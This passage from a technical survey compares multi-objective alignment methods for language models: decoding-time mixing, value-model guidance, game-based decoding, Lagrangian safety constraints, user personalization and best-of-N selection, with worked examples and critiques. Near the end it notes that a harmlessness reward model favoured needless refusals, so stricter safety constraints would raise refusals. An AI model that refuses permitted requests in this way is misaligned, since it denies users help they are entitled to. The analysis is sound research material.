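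In another experiment, Shi and colleagues stopped training early to test MOD with imperfect experts. They combined three experts, for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and repeated the comparison for four different training penalties. MOD's average score was 1.6 to 4.7 points higher than merging's in all four cases, where most scores were near 57. MOD beat the best single expert in only two cases.

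MOD can also combine models that merging cannot. Shi and colleagues mixed a coding model with seven billion parameters and two general models with thirteen billion, all from the TÜLU-2 family:

| Model or mixture | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxic output | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model (7B) | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.68 |
| Safety-tuned model (13B) | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General preference model (13B) | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
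| Equal mixture | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% general | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.12 |

The last mixture beat the coding model on every test, including coding. The equal mixture was worse at coding than any of its three members, so a developer has to test the proportions. The derivation doesn't explain these results because it assumes that all the experts started from the same reference model, which is impossible for models of different sizes.

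### Steering one model with smaller networks

In MOD, an expert contributes only through its ratio to the reference model, since β log(p_k/π_ref) is the reward it learned. A developer can therefore keep one large model and train a smaller one to supply that reward at each token. However, a reward model scores finished responses, while decoding requires predicting at each step which token will lead to a good one.

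*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a value model, a network that reads an unfinished text and predicts the final score. With one value model per objective, the rule for the next token is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\,V_k(s,a)\Big),$$

where *s* is the prompt with the text so far, *a* is a candidate token and V_k(s, a) is the predicted score on objective *k* if *a* comes next. As Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, apply this rule, each token takes four steps:

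1. The frozen model computes its next-token probabilities, and the program keeps only the most likely candidates.
2. Each value model reads the text with each candidate added and predicts a final score.
3. The program combines the predictions with the user's preference vector, multiplies each candidate's probability by the exponential factor, and rescales.
4. It draws one token from the result, adds it to the text and starts again.

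Controlled decoding trains its value models on text written by the reference model, so they predict the score a response would get if the reference model wrote the rest. These predictions are too low because guidance will also influence the remaining tokens. Suppose that after one token, 10% of the reference model's continuations score 1 and the rest score 0. The token's predicted score is 0.1, which is lower than that of a token that always leads to a score of 0.5. But a guided model would favour the good continuations, so with β at 0.1 the first token is worth about 0.77 after subtracting the KL penalty.

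MAVIS corrects this by training the value model repeatedly. The reference model first writes a tree of responses to each prompt, branching at random points. A reward model scores the finished responses, and each branching point gets the average score of the responses below it. The value model learns to predict these averages. The guided model then writes new trees, the value model trains on those, and the cycle repeats. Carleton and colleagues prove that each round leaves the guided model at least as good as before. The proof covers one objective at a time, assumes exact values and applies to an idealised process with no fixed end.

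The proof also leaves a gap when objectives are combined. Each value model in MAVIS learns to predict the score reached when guidance serves only its own objective. In the example with the shared first word, the best achievable helpfulness after "You" is high because the text can continue as A, and the best achievable harmlessness is high because it can continue as B. Both values are about 0.93, so their average is well above the 0.7 for "Some", although no single continuation achieves both. The rule therefore gives C a probability of 0.024, just as MOD did. The cruder values from the reference model avoid this mistake here, because they predict 0.5 on each objective after "You", and the rule then gives C exactly the optimal 0.649. Average scores under one fixed model add up correctly across objectives, whereas best achievable scores do not. Improving each value model separately can therefore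 make the combined result worse, and how often this matters in real text is an empirical question.

### Results for MAVIS

The value models in MAVIS start from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and guide Llama-2 models with seven or thirteen billion. Carleton and colleagues used four rounds of training for helpfulness, three for harmlessness and two for humour on the smaller model. In the plotted Pareto fronts, MAVIS did better than MOD and rewarded soups, and it matched or exceeded models trained separately for each preference vector.

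With a single objective, MAVIS scored higher than a PPO-trained model in eight of ten comparisons, usually at a similar KL divergence. For helpfulness on the seven-billion-parameter model, MAVIS scored 2.31 and PPO scored 2.10. However, the researchers kept adding rounds until MAVIS beat the baselines on the test prompts at a similar or lower divergence. The comparisons therefore show that value models can reach these scores, but they are weak evidence of how well MAVIS would score if a developer fixed the number of rounds in advance.

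A separate language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, also judged answers written with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally. Each figure below comes from 200 judgements on 100 prompts.

| MAVIS compared with | Base model | MAVIS win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | Llama-2 7B | 56.5% |
| MOD | Llama-2 13B | 59.5% |
| Rewarded soups | Llama-2 7B | 67.5% |
| Rewarded soups | Llama-2 13B | 62% |
| MO-ODPO (preference in the prompt) | Llama-2 7B | 35.5% |
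| MO-ODPO (preference in the prompt) | Llama-2 13B | 62% |
| PARM | Alpaca 7B | 52% |

MAVIS beat soups by a wider margin than it beat MOD on both base models, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that combining predictions works somewhat better than merging weights. MO-ODPO clearly did best on the smaller model when the objectives were weighted equally, but its answers changed much less when the preference vector changed.

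Small value models can still take a lot of compute to train, because training requires generating and scoring all the trees. For two summarisation objectives on the larger model, MAVIS needed about 19.3 GPU hours and PPO just under 17. Carleton and colleagues also compressed their three value models into one network with three outputs. This network still beat rewarded soups on five of six mixtures of the three objectives.

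### Reward models for every token

GenARM (2024) trains a separate autoregressive reward model for each objective. Each is a small language model that scores every token as the text is written, trained on ordinary preference pairs so that the preferred response's token scores add up to a higher total. During decoding, GenARM weights each model's scores by the preference vector and adds them together. PARM (2025) replaces these models with one reward model that takes the preference vector as an input, as a conditioned language model does. Only one reward model has to run, but it must be retrained to add an objective.

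It isn't clear whether GenARM or PARM guides better. Carleton and colleagues left GenARM out of their comparison because earlier tests had consistently favoured PARM. They found that MAVIS's best helpfulness score was 36% higher than PARM's and its best harmlessness score was 22% higher, although their judge found almost no difference between the two methods at the even split. In a second comparison, described below, GenARM did slightly better than PARM on two base models.

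In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to this way of scoring tokens. First, a preference between two complete responses does not show which words mattered, so the reward model may raise the total by giving high scores to neutral words such as "and". Second, they argue that the large model ends up imitating the small reward model, whose abilities limit the result.

The first objection seems right in principle. The second depends on how strongly the program steers. The base model's own probabilities are still in the formula, and they dominate wherever the token scores are similar. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which GenARM's hypervolume rose from 111 to 262 when the base model grew from 7 to 65 billion parameters, while the reward models stayed at 7 billion. A larger base model should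 have made little difference if the guide alone set the limit.

### When no single preference vector decides

Robust multi-objective decoding (2025) is for developers who want no objective to do badly. According to Carleton and colleagues, it also adds up value models but aims to maximise the score of the lowest-scoring objective, so the user doesn't supply the proportions.

The effect is easiest to see when the reference model is lopsided. Suppose that it gave A a probability of 0.7, B 0.1 and C 0.2. With β at 0.1, an even preference vector leads to an average helpfulness of 0.76 and an average harmlessness of 0.50. Moving the vector to about (0.40, 0.60) brings both to 0.65, which is the best that the worse-off objective can do once the KL penalty is counted. As with weighted sums, the scores need a common scale first. (Other methods hold some objectives above fixed levels, with multipliers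 set during decoding.)

Chen and colleagues give up the direct sum of scores altogether. Their method, CAGE, treats decoding as a common-agency game, a model from economics in which several parties pay one agent to act in their interest. The agent is the language model and each objective is a player. For each of the 50 most likely tokens, player *j* makes an offer y_j between zero and its weighted score w_j q_j. If *Y* is the sum of the offers, the next-token distribution is

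$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(Y(a)/\tau\big),$$

where τ plays the role of β. Each player's payoff is the average, over this distribution, of its weighted score minus its own offer. An algorithm adjusts one player's offers at a time, holding the others fixed, until none of them changes by more than a small tolerance. It then draws or picks the token and solves the game again for the next one.

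Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution is unique. They also state that it maximises the ordinary weighted reward minus two penalties: the KL penalty multiplied by the number of objectives, and a further penalty for making any candidate much less likely than before. If so, CAGE is a weighted sum with stronger regularisation, which is odd for a method presented as an alternative to weighted sums.

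The three-response example does not fit that description. Suppose A, B and C are candidate tokens, τ is 0.1 and the weights are equal. The theorem implies that the game should leave the reference probabilities unchanged, with C at 0.2, but solving the game as Chen and colleagues define it gives C only 0.15. Each player offers about 0.26 on its own favourite and 0.12 on C, because it would gain from C but prefers that the other player make the offer. The two offers on C therefore add up to less than the single offer on A or B. A plain weighted sum would have given C 0.65. A game between objectives can thus underweight a compromise that is acceptable to both, and the theorem probably needs a further condition.

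The experimental results are nevertheless strong. Chen and colleagues balanced helpfulness and harmlessness on 1,000 test prompts. They measured hypervolume and the mean inner product, and higher is better for both. To compute the mean inner product, they multiplied each preference vector by the scores it produced and averaged the results.

| Method | Hypervolume, 7B base | Mean inner product, 7B base | Hypervolume, 65B base | Mean inner product, 65B base |
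|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114.05 | 0.513 | not given | not given |
| GenARM | 110.66 | 0.506 | 262.23 | 0.722 |
| PARM | 102.64 | 0.502 | 221.96 | 0.657 |
| CAGE | 261.26 | 0.795 | 356.32 | 0.828 |

On the smaller base model, CAGE's hypervolume was 2.3 times that of the best alternative. A version that uses one conditioned reward model, like PARM's, reached 176.60. CAGE's advantage over GenARM nearly disappeared with three objectives on assistant conversations (7.26 against 7.17). GenARM did better when harmlessness was traded against humour.

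The larger gap is hard to interpret for three reasons. The reward models that supplied CAGE's scores also graded the answers. The paper describes MOD as combining models "in parameter space", which is merging, so it is unclear which method the MOD figures represent. A method that steers harder will also usually score higher on the rewards it steers by. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, as Carleton and colleagues tried to do, would help separate the benefit of the game from the benefit of stronger steering.

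### Contrastive prompts and hybrids

A developer can also steer a model without training anything. The program runs the same model under two contrasting instructions, such as "answer carefully" and "answer carelessly". The difference between the two sets of log-probabilities shows which tokens carefulness favours, and the program adds a multiple of that difference to the ordinary logits. *Linear Alignment* (2024) describes a method of this kind. Each objective needs a pair of instructions and a number that sets its strength. The method can only amplify distinctions that the model already makes in response to instructions.

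Shen and colleagues use such a contrast to prepare training data. They compare how likely each token of an existing response is under a helpful instruction and under an unhelpful one. Tokens with a large difference get a positive reward if annotators preferred the response and a negative reward if they did not. All other tokens get zero. A small "doctor" model learns from these rewards and guides the large "patient" model, whose weights stay fixed. This addresses their objection about neutral words, provided that the two instructions capture what the annotators cared about.

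Two hybrids change the weights first and then guide the decoding. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* uses multi-head DPO, which trains one shared network with a separate output layer for each objective. The method can add the logits from these layers in any proportion, a special case in which merging weights and combining predictions give the same result. A reward model that scores partial answers then guides the search. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merges several models into a base suited to the user's preferences, merges the value models into a single guide, and uses the guide to steer the base. This avoids running one guide per objective but, like rewarded soups, depends on averaged networks still working.

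The methods differ most in what a developer has to train:

| Method | What training produces | Size in the experiments above | To add an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | One expert per objective | 7 or 13 billion parameters each, or an adapter on a shared model | Train another expert |
| MAVIS | One value model per objective | 1.1 billion each | Train another value model |
| GenARM | One token-level reward model per objective | 1.1 or 7 billion each | Train another reward model |
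| PARM | One reward model that reads the preference vector | 7 billion | Retrain the reward model |
| CAGE | Nothing beyond its token-level reward models | 7 billion each for the safety task | Train another reward model |
| Contrastive prompts | Nothing | None | Write another pair of instructions |

Chen and colleagues call CAGE "training-free". The game itself involves no training, but it needs reward models that have been trained. All of these methods except contrastive prompts have to run their trained networks for every token of every answer.

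## Fitting multipliers for constraints and coefficients for users

Most of the methods so far rely on a person to choose the preference vector. But an operator may know only that the model has to reach a certain level of safety, and a user may know only which of two answers reads better. A program can instead use data to fit a multiplier for each of the operator's constraints or a short list of coefficients for each user.

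### From all possible models to one number

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, look for the most helpful model whose average safety score beats the reference model's by a chosen margin. They prefer a margin to an absolute level because it doesn't depend on the safety model's arbitrary zero point. The margin can also be negative, in which case it limits how far safety may fall. Writing r for the main reward, gⱼ for safety score *j* and bⱼ for the reference model's average plus the margin, the problem is

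$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g_j]\ge b_j\ \text{ for every } j.$$

The unknown here is a whole distribution over responses. To reduce it to a few numbers, Huang and colleagues write the Lagrangian, which moves the constraints into the objective with a nonnegative multiplier for each:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r+\sum_j\lambda_j\,(g_j-b_j)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

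For any fixed multipliers, this is the regularised objective again with a different reward, and its solution is the reference model reweighted by an exponential. Substituting that solution removes π and leaves the dual function, which depends only on the multipliers:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\sum_j\lambda_j\,(g_j(x,y)-b_j)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

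The right multipliers minimize D. For a model that meets the constraints, the added terms are zero or positive, so for any choice of multipliers, D(λ) is an upper bound on the best result such a model can achieve. The lowest bound equals that best result if some model meets every constraint by some margin. If no model can meet them all, D typically keeps falling as the multipliers grow, and no finite multipliers minimize it.

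In the three-response example, suppose that β is 0.1 and an operator wants as much helpfulness as possible but requires average harmlessness of at least 0.5. The reference model averages 0.54, so the required margin over the reference model is −0.04.

| Multiplier | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
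| 0 | 0.976 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.993 | 0.017 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.546 | 0.004 | 0.450 | 0.861 | 0.319 | 0.719 |
| 0.654 | 0.290 | 0.009 | 0.701 | 0.780 | 0.500 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.932 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.746 |

The minimum is at a multiplier of about 0.65, where harmlessness is exactly at the required level. The resulting model has an average helpfulness of 0.780 and a KL penalty of 0.075. The difference, 0.705, equals D.

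D is also easy to minimise because, as Huang and colleagues prove, it is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Its slope in the direction of λⱼ is the average safety score of the reweighted model minus bⱼ, which is negative when the model is not safe enough and positive when it is safer than necessary. Its curvature is the covariance of the safety scores divided by β. The solution is unique unless one safety score can be computed from the others, in which case different multipliers can produce the same model.

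An operator who wants the worst-off objective to do as well as possible can find a preference vector by minimising the same function, D, over preference vectors instead of multipliers. Huang and colleagues leave this for future work. The minimum can give weight to more than one objective, contrary to their statement that it puts all the weight on a single one. With the lopsided reference model from the discussion of robust decoding, for example, the best vector gives weight to both objectives.

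### Estimating the multiplier from saved samples

With real prompts nobody can compute the inner average in D exactly, but sampled responses can estimate it. The procedure for one constraint is as follows:

1. The reference model writes many responses to each prompt. A reward model and a safety model score them, and the program saves the scores.
2. For a trial value of λ, the program gives each saved response a share proportional to exp((r + λg)/β), rescaled so that the shares for each prompt sum to one.
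3. It uses these shares to compute the average safety score, first within each prompt and then across prompts, and subtracts the required level.
4. If the result is negative, it raises λ. If the result is positive, it lowers λ, though never below zero. It then returns to the second step.

The language model runs only in the first step, and everything after that is arithmetic on a table of scores. The same table works for other margins and values of β. *Safe RLHF* instead adjusts its multiplier during training and needs new responses from the changing model for each adjustment.

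Huang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The multiplier stabilized at about 600 prompts, at least for reasonably large margins. The number of responses per prompt mattered more. With fewer than about 100, the fitted multiplier came out too large, especially when the margin was hard to meet, probably because reweighting can only use responses that were sampled. A response the reference model writes 1% of the time is missing from 16 samples in 85% of cases and from 128 samples in 28% of cases. If the safest responses are missing, the multiplier must be larger to meet the margin with the remaining ones. This error makes the model safer than intended but somewhat less helpful.

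### Retraining with the multiplier, or sampling with it

After finding the multiplier, Huang and colleagues train the language model only once. Their first method, MoCAN, takes pairs of responses, scores each response with r + λg, and picks a winner at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Training the model on these artificial preferences with DPO approximates the constrained optimum. This took about 15 hours per model on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

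The saved scores also predict how much safer the trained model should be, which makes the method easy to check. Huang and colleagues did this using Alpaca-7B with *Safe RLHF*'s reward and cost models. They trained eight models, each with a different multiplier, and compared the predicted and measured changes in the average safety score.

| Multiplier | Predicted change | Measured change (95% interval) |
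|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the interval, one of them right at its edge. The other two were slightly too low, so those models were safer than predicted. This is impressive because the prediction assumes an ideal distribution over responses, which the trained models had to approximate with DPO and small adapters. However, the same safety model supplied the scores for the fit and measured the result, so the agreement shows that training made the answers safer by that model's scores, but not that people would find them safer. GPT-4-turbo, which played no part in the fit, judged that MoCAN balanced helpfulness and safety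 better than the other methods tested, including DPO and *Safe RLHF*. All these results are for one constraint and a seven-billion-parameter model.

Their second method, PECAN, is for developers who have preference data but no reward models. It trains one DPO model on the helpfulness judgements and one on the safety judgements, then uses β log(π/π_ref) from each as the score. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which Huang and colleagues partly attribute to poor calibration. The DPO models' scores matched the probability of human preferences less closely than the reward models' scores did.

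A fitted multiplier can also be used without retraining. A program can draw several responses to each new prompt from the reference model and choose one at random with probability proportional to exp((r + λg)/β). This applies the second step of the fitting procedure to live responses. With enough candidates, it produces the same distribution that retraining aims for, and the requirement can be made stricter with a new value of λ instead of a new training run.

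The averages depend on the number of candidates, though. In the example, with the multiplier at 0.654 and eight candidates, average harmlessness is about 0.43 instead of 0.5, mainly because about one set in six doesn't include C. Always choosing the top-scoring candidate doesn't reproduce the fitted trade-off either. C has the highest combined score, so the program would pick it whenever it was available, and with many candidates both averages would be close to 0.7 instead of 0.78 and 0.5. An operator should therefore fit the multiplier for the selection procedure the program will use.

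### Setting multipliers during decoding

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the same duality to each token as the model writes it. The title refers to Herbert Simon's idea that people often "satisfice", meaning they pursue one main goal and ask only that the others reach an acceptable level. To support this, the paper reports an experiment on harmlessness in which a reward model scored responses between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or above to be harmless, so raising the score further brought little benefit.

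The method, SITAlign, chooses each token in four steps:

1. It takes ten likely next tokens from the base model.
2. For each token and each objective, it samples ways in which the text might continue and averages their scores.
3. It computes a multiplier for every secondary objective, so that the expected final score on each reaches its minimum.
4. It combines the scores using these multipliers, reweights the tokens as in controlled decoding, and picks the next one.

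This constraint is stricter than those in MoCAN and *Safe RLHF*, which apply only to the average over prompts. SITAlign aims for the minimum at every token of every answer. That may be impossible if the text so far is already bad, because all ten candidates might then lead to scores below the minimum, whatever the multiplier.

The third step uses an approximation because, according to the paper, minimising the dual function iteratively at every token would be too slow. This seems doubtful, since once the program has the ten tokens' scores, the dual function is a sum of ten terms, and minimising it takes almost no time compared with sampling the continuations. Even with one continuation per candidate, a 200-token answer requires 2,000 continuations.

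The approximation replaces the dual function with a quadratic, whose minimum has a formula. For one constraint, a quadratic centred on a multiplier of zero gives

$$\lambda\approx\frac{\beta\,(b-m)}{v},$$

where *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of the secondary score when the model serves only the main objective. This works well under a strong KL penalty. If A, B and C are candidate tokens, β is 1 and the required harmlessness is 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 and the exact multiplier is 0.72. With β at 0.1, it gives 4.1 instead of 0.65, and the program would almost always choose B, the unhelpful response.

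A different problem is that the formula printed in the paper centres the quadratic on the point where every multiplier is zero, including the main objective's, which the method fixes at 1. The formula therefore uses the base model's average harmlessness, before any steering towards helpfulness. In the example, that average is 0.54, which already exceeds 0.5, so the formula sets the harmlessness multiplier to zero. Steering towards helpfulness with β at 0.1 then lowers harmlessness to 0.017. The implementation may handle this differently, but the formula as printed can miss a constraint violation caused by the steering itself.

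The paper's theorems don't rule this out. They bound how far SITAlign falls short of the optimal Lagrangian, first with exact multipliers and then with approximate ones. The second bound uses the largest possible error in the multipliers, so it doesn't shrink as the approximation improves. The Lagrangian also adds helpfulness and constraint satisfaction together, so one can partly make up for the other, and a small gap in the Lagrangian does not show that the model meets its constraints. In the example, the model that ignores harmlessness falls only 0.11 short of the optimal value of 0.705, even though it misses the required level of harmlessness by 0.48.

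SITAlign steered three models with about seven billion parameters. In two tasks, the main objective was helpfulness, with a minimum for harmlessness in one and for humour in the other. In the third, it was the quality of summaries, with a minimum for faithfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of a baseline model, and the paper reports the rate of wins and ties. SITAlign's rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's on the harmlessness task and about 10% higher on the humour task.

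MOD scored higher on the objectives that had a minimum, so a preference vector with more weight on helpfulness might have closed part of the gap. The requirement was also modest: to win or tie against the baseline half of the time. The cut-offs that achieved this were −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour, and raising them improved the secondary objective at the expense of helpfulness before the gains levelled off. An operator can tune such a cut-off by observing its effects, as with a preference vector, but a minimum score does not by itself say how often answers will be unsafe. (Thresholds fitted on labelled examples can come with guarantees of that kind.)

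### Describing a user with a few coefficients

A multiplier encodes one operator's requirement for everyone. Users differ from one another, and training a reward model for each of them would take thousands of comparisons per person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same few ingredients. Their method, PReF, gives user *i* the reward

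$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}c_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

All users share the same base reward functions φⱼ and differ only in their coefficients cᵢⱼ. Unlike the entries of a preference vector, the coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. For example, a user who dislikes formal answers has a negative coefficient on formality.

PReF learns the base functions from users' preferences, so nobody has to name them in advance. Its training data is a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where each entry records which response the user preferred. The model predicts each entry with the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the coefficients and the base functions together. This joint problem has many poor local solutions, so training starts with a singular value decomposition of the table, which finds the main patterns of agreement and disagreement between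 users. A penalty on large coefficients keeps training stable. Without either step, results varied much more between runs.

For a new user, the base functions φ stay fixed and only the user's list of coefficients, c, is fitted. The probability that the user prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is σ(c·[φ(*y*₁) − φ(*y*₂)]), so fitting c is ordinary logistic regression. It has a single best solution, and with about six coefficients it needs little data.

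Choosing the questions well further reduces the data needed. If a user has answered several questions about short and long responses but none about tone, another question on length would add little. PReF keeps a matrix that records how much information the answers so far have given about each direction of the coefficient space. It finds the least explored direction, then steers the language model to write two responses at opposite ends of it. Predictions from 15 questions chosen this way were as good as those from more than 40 chosen at random.

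The first dataset had 84 simulated users, each with two of fourteen traits, such as a liking for concise answers. A language model playing each user supplied 100 preferences. The second, PRISM, contains the judgements of about 1,500 real people, but hardly any of them judged the same pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues added simulated judgements. On both datasets, PReF needed only five answers from a new user to predict their preferences better than a single shared reward model. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to reach the same accuracy as PReF.

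Two earlier methods also adapt a reward model to individual users: VPL, which encodes the user's answers as a hidden vector, and PAL, which scores a response by its distance from the user's ideal point. The table compares all three on the first dataset. (The paper's text describes the figures as a measure of how well each method classifies preferences, while the caption calls them win rates.)

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
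|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

People in the PRISM study had also written instructions describing how they wanted a model to behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses beat them 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. This suggests that people show their preferences more accurately by choosing than by describing them, although simulated judges decided these comparisons.

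Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF used the first 15 comparisons to fit the volunteer's coefficients. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's usual answer and a personalised version of it. The personalised version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%), a good result given that the base functions were learned entirely from simulated users. But the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from personal coefficients and how much from changes that most of the volunteers would have liked. Comparing each personalised answer with one made for a different volunteer would separate the two.

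LoRe (2025) belongs to the same family. It trains a preference model on comparisons from many people, then learns a new user's weights from that user's own comparisons, according to *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025). Those weights guide the language model as it writes, so LoRe, like PReF, can serve a new user without retraining.

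### A taste that the shared functions miss

The assumption behind these methods fails for a user who cares about something the base functions don't measure. Suppose the functions measure only helpfulness and harmlessness, and a user wants short answers. If two responses are equally helpful and harmless but differ in length, the model predicts a 50% chance that the user will prefer either one, whatever the coefficients are, so asking the user more questions won't help.

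The fit can also be wrong even when it explains every answer the user gave. In the three-response example, suppose that A is a long, full answer, C is somewhat shorter, and B is a one-line refusal. The user likes shorter responses, so prefers B to C and C to A. This is also the order of their harmlessness scores (1, 0.7 and 0), so the program gives weight to harmlessness and none to helpfulness. With those weights, it would choose a long refusal over a short, complete answer, which is the opposite of what the user wants.

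The simulated experiments provide little evidence about such users, because the new users in the first dataset had traits from the same set of fourteen as the users in training. The volunteers are a better test, since their tastes didn't have to match the simulated traits, but an average of 67% can include some people for whom the method worked badly. Adding base functions would cover more tastes but require more questions. With 40 answers per user on PRISM, using more than six functions brought little improvement. Checking the predictions against a few held-back comparisons on varied prompts is probably the simplest way to find out whether the base functions fit a user.

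### Searching for one good answer

Pădurean and colleagues' own method, UserAlign, uses a general-purpose embedding model instead of shared base functions. The model turns each text or image response into a list of numbers. UserAlign represents the user's taste as a vector with one coefficient per number, so 64 for most of the text tasks and 512 for images. A few comparisons can't determine that many coefficients, but UserAlign only has to find the user's favourite in a fixed pool of 20 texts or 40 images.

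In each round, the program picks the response that looks best under the current estimate. It then looks for the response that could beat this one by the largest margin under any vector still consistent with the user's answers. The user compares the two, and the program updates its estimate. When no other response could win by more than a small margin, the program stops and returns its current pick.

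UserAlign needs fewer questions because it treats every answer as free of error, so each answer rules out all the coefficient vectors inconsistent with it. Suppose the only features are helpfulness and harmlessness, both with nonnegative coefficients. A user who prefers C to A must give helpfulness at most 70% of the total, and a user who prefers C to B must give it at least 30%. C is the best response anywhere between those limits, so these two answers are enough to choose it without knowing whether the user's split is 40/60 or 60/40.

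If a user's answers contradict each other, perhaps because of a misclick, no vector fits them all, and the program uses its single best estimate instead. No challenger can beat the favourite under that estimate, so the questioning ends at once.

Pădurean and colleagues prove that a more cautious version, which allows for errors, returns a nearly optimal response with high probability. Its limit on the number of questions grows with the number of features and faster than the square of the pool size. For 20 texts and 64 features, the limit is in the tens of thousands even before its other factors are included, although a pool of 20 contains only 190 pairs. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why a few questions are enough in practice. They report that the version that doesn't allow for errors works with few questions for simulated and real users, on tasks such as planning dinner, choosing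 a destination and designing a video game character.

UserAlign learns a user's preferences for one request only. The next question starts with a new pool and no recorded preferences, whereas PReF's coefficients carry over to every later prompt. UserAlign is better suited to requests where the user is happy to compare several options, such as requests for an illustration, than to ordinary conversation.

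### The networks behind the numbers

All these methods fit their numbers to the outputs of much larger networks:

| Method | Numbers fitted | Data used for the fit | Trained networks that supply the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | One multiplier per constraint | 128,000 scored responses in the illustration | A reward model and a cost model, 7 billion parameters each |
| SITAlign | One multiplier per secondary objective, at every token | Sampled continuations of ten candidate tokens | One reward model per objective, 8 billion parameters for harmlessness |
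| PReF | One coefficient per base function | 10 to 20 comparisons per user | A shared reward network, 0.5 billion parameters in most experiments |
| UserAlign | 64 or 512 coefficients in most tasks | A few comparisons per request | A general-purpose embedding model |

The fitted multipliers and coefficients are meaningful only with the scoring networks used to fit them. Doubling all of a safety model's scores halves the right multiplier. Retraining can reorder or mix PReF's base functions, which would make every stored coefficient useless. A developer who replaces the scoring network therefore has to fit the numbers again, though this is quick if the scored responses or the users' comparisons are still available.

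Errors in the scores are harder to fix. Huang and colleagues prove that the true safety gain falls short of the margin by at most the safety model's typical error times a factor that grows as the new model moves away from the reference model. In the three-response example, the factor is about 1.9, so if the safety model's score differences are typically off by 0.1, true harmlessness could be as low as 0.31 when the fitted value is 0.5. For a language model with a KL divergence of 10 from its reference, the factor is more than 100, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

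A larger multiplier also makes the language model follow the safety scores more closely, including where they are wrong. The harmlessness model in Lee and colleagues' study, for example, rewarded needless refusals. Requiring a higher score from it would produce more of these refusals and still raise the measured safety score.

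## Choosing among finished responses with a calibrated threshold

A language model that samples its answers rarely writes the same one twice, so a program can collect several answers to a prompt and return whichever serves the objectives best. This is best-of-N selection:

1. The frozen model writes N responses to the prompt.
2. Each reward model scores every response.
3. The program multiplies each score by its entry in the preference vector, adds up the results and returns the response with the highest total.

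In the three-response example, C has the highest total under an equal preference vector, so the program returns it whenever the model generates it. The reference model writes C 20% of the time, so C appears among four responses 59% of the time and among sixteen 97% of the time. Increasing N favors high-scoring responses more strongly, as reducing β does. With four or five responses, the program returns C at close to the 65% rate that was optimal with β at 0.1. If the operator changes the preference vector to (0.8, 0.2), the program re-ranks the responses using their saved scores and returns A, without generating anything new.

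### Putting the scores on one scale

Step 3 relies on the scores being comparable, but Karmakar and colleagues showed that objectives with widely spread scores get extra influence. For example, the harmlessness model might score from 0 to 10 and the helpfulness model from 0 to 1, with a preference vector of (0.5, 0.5).

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total of raw scores | Total of normalised scores |
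|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5.00 | −0.16 |
| C | 0.7 | 7 | 3.85 | 0.32 |

With raw scores, the program picks B, which is harmless but useless. When it subtracts each objective's mean and divides by the standard deviation, it picks C instead. The last column would be the same whether harmlessness ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000.

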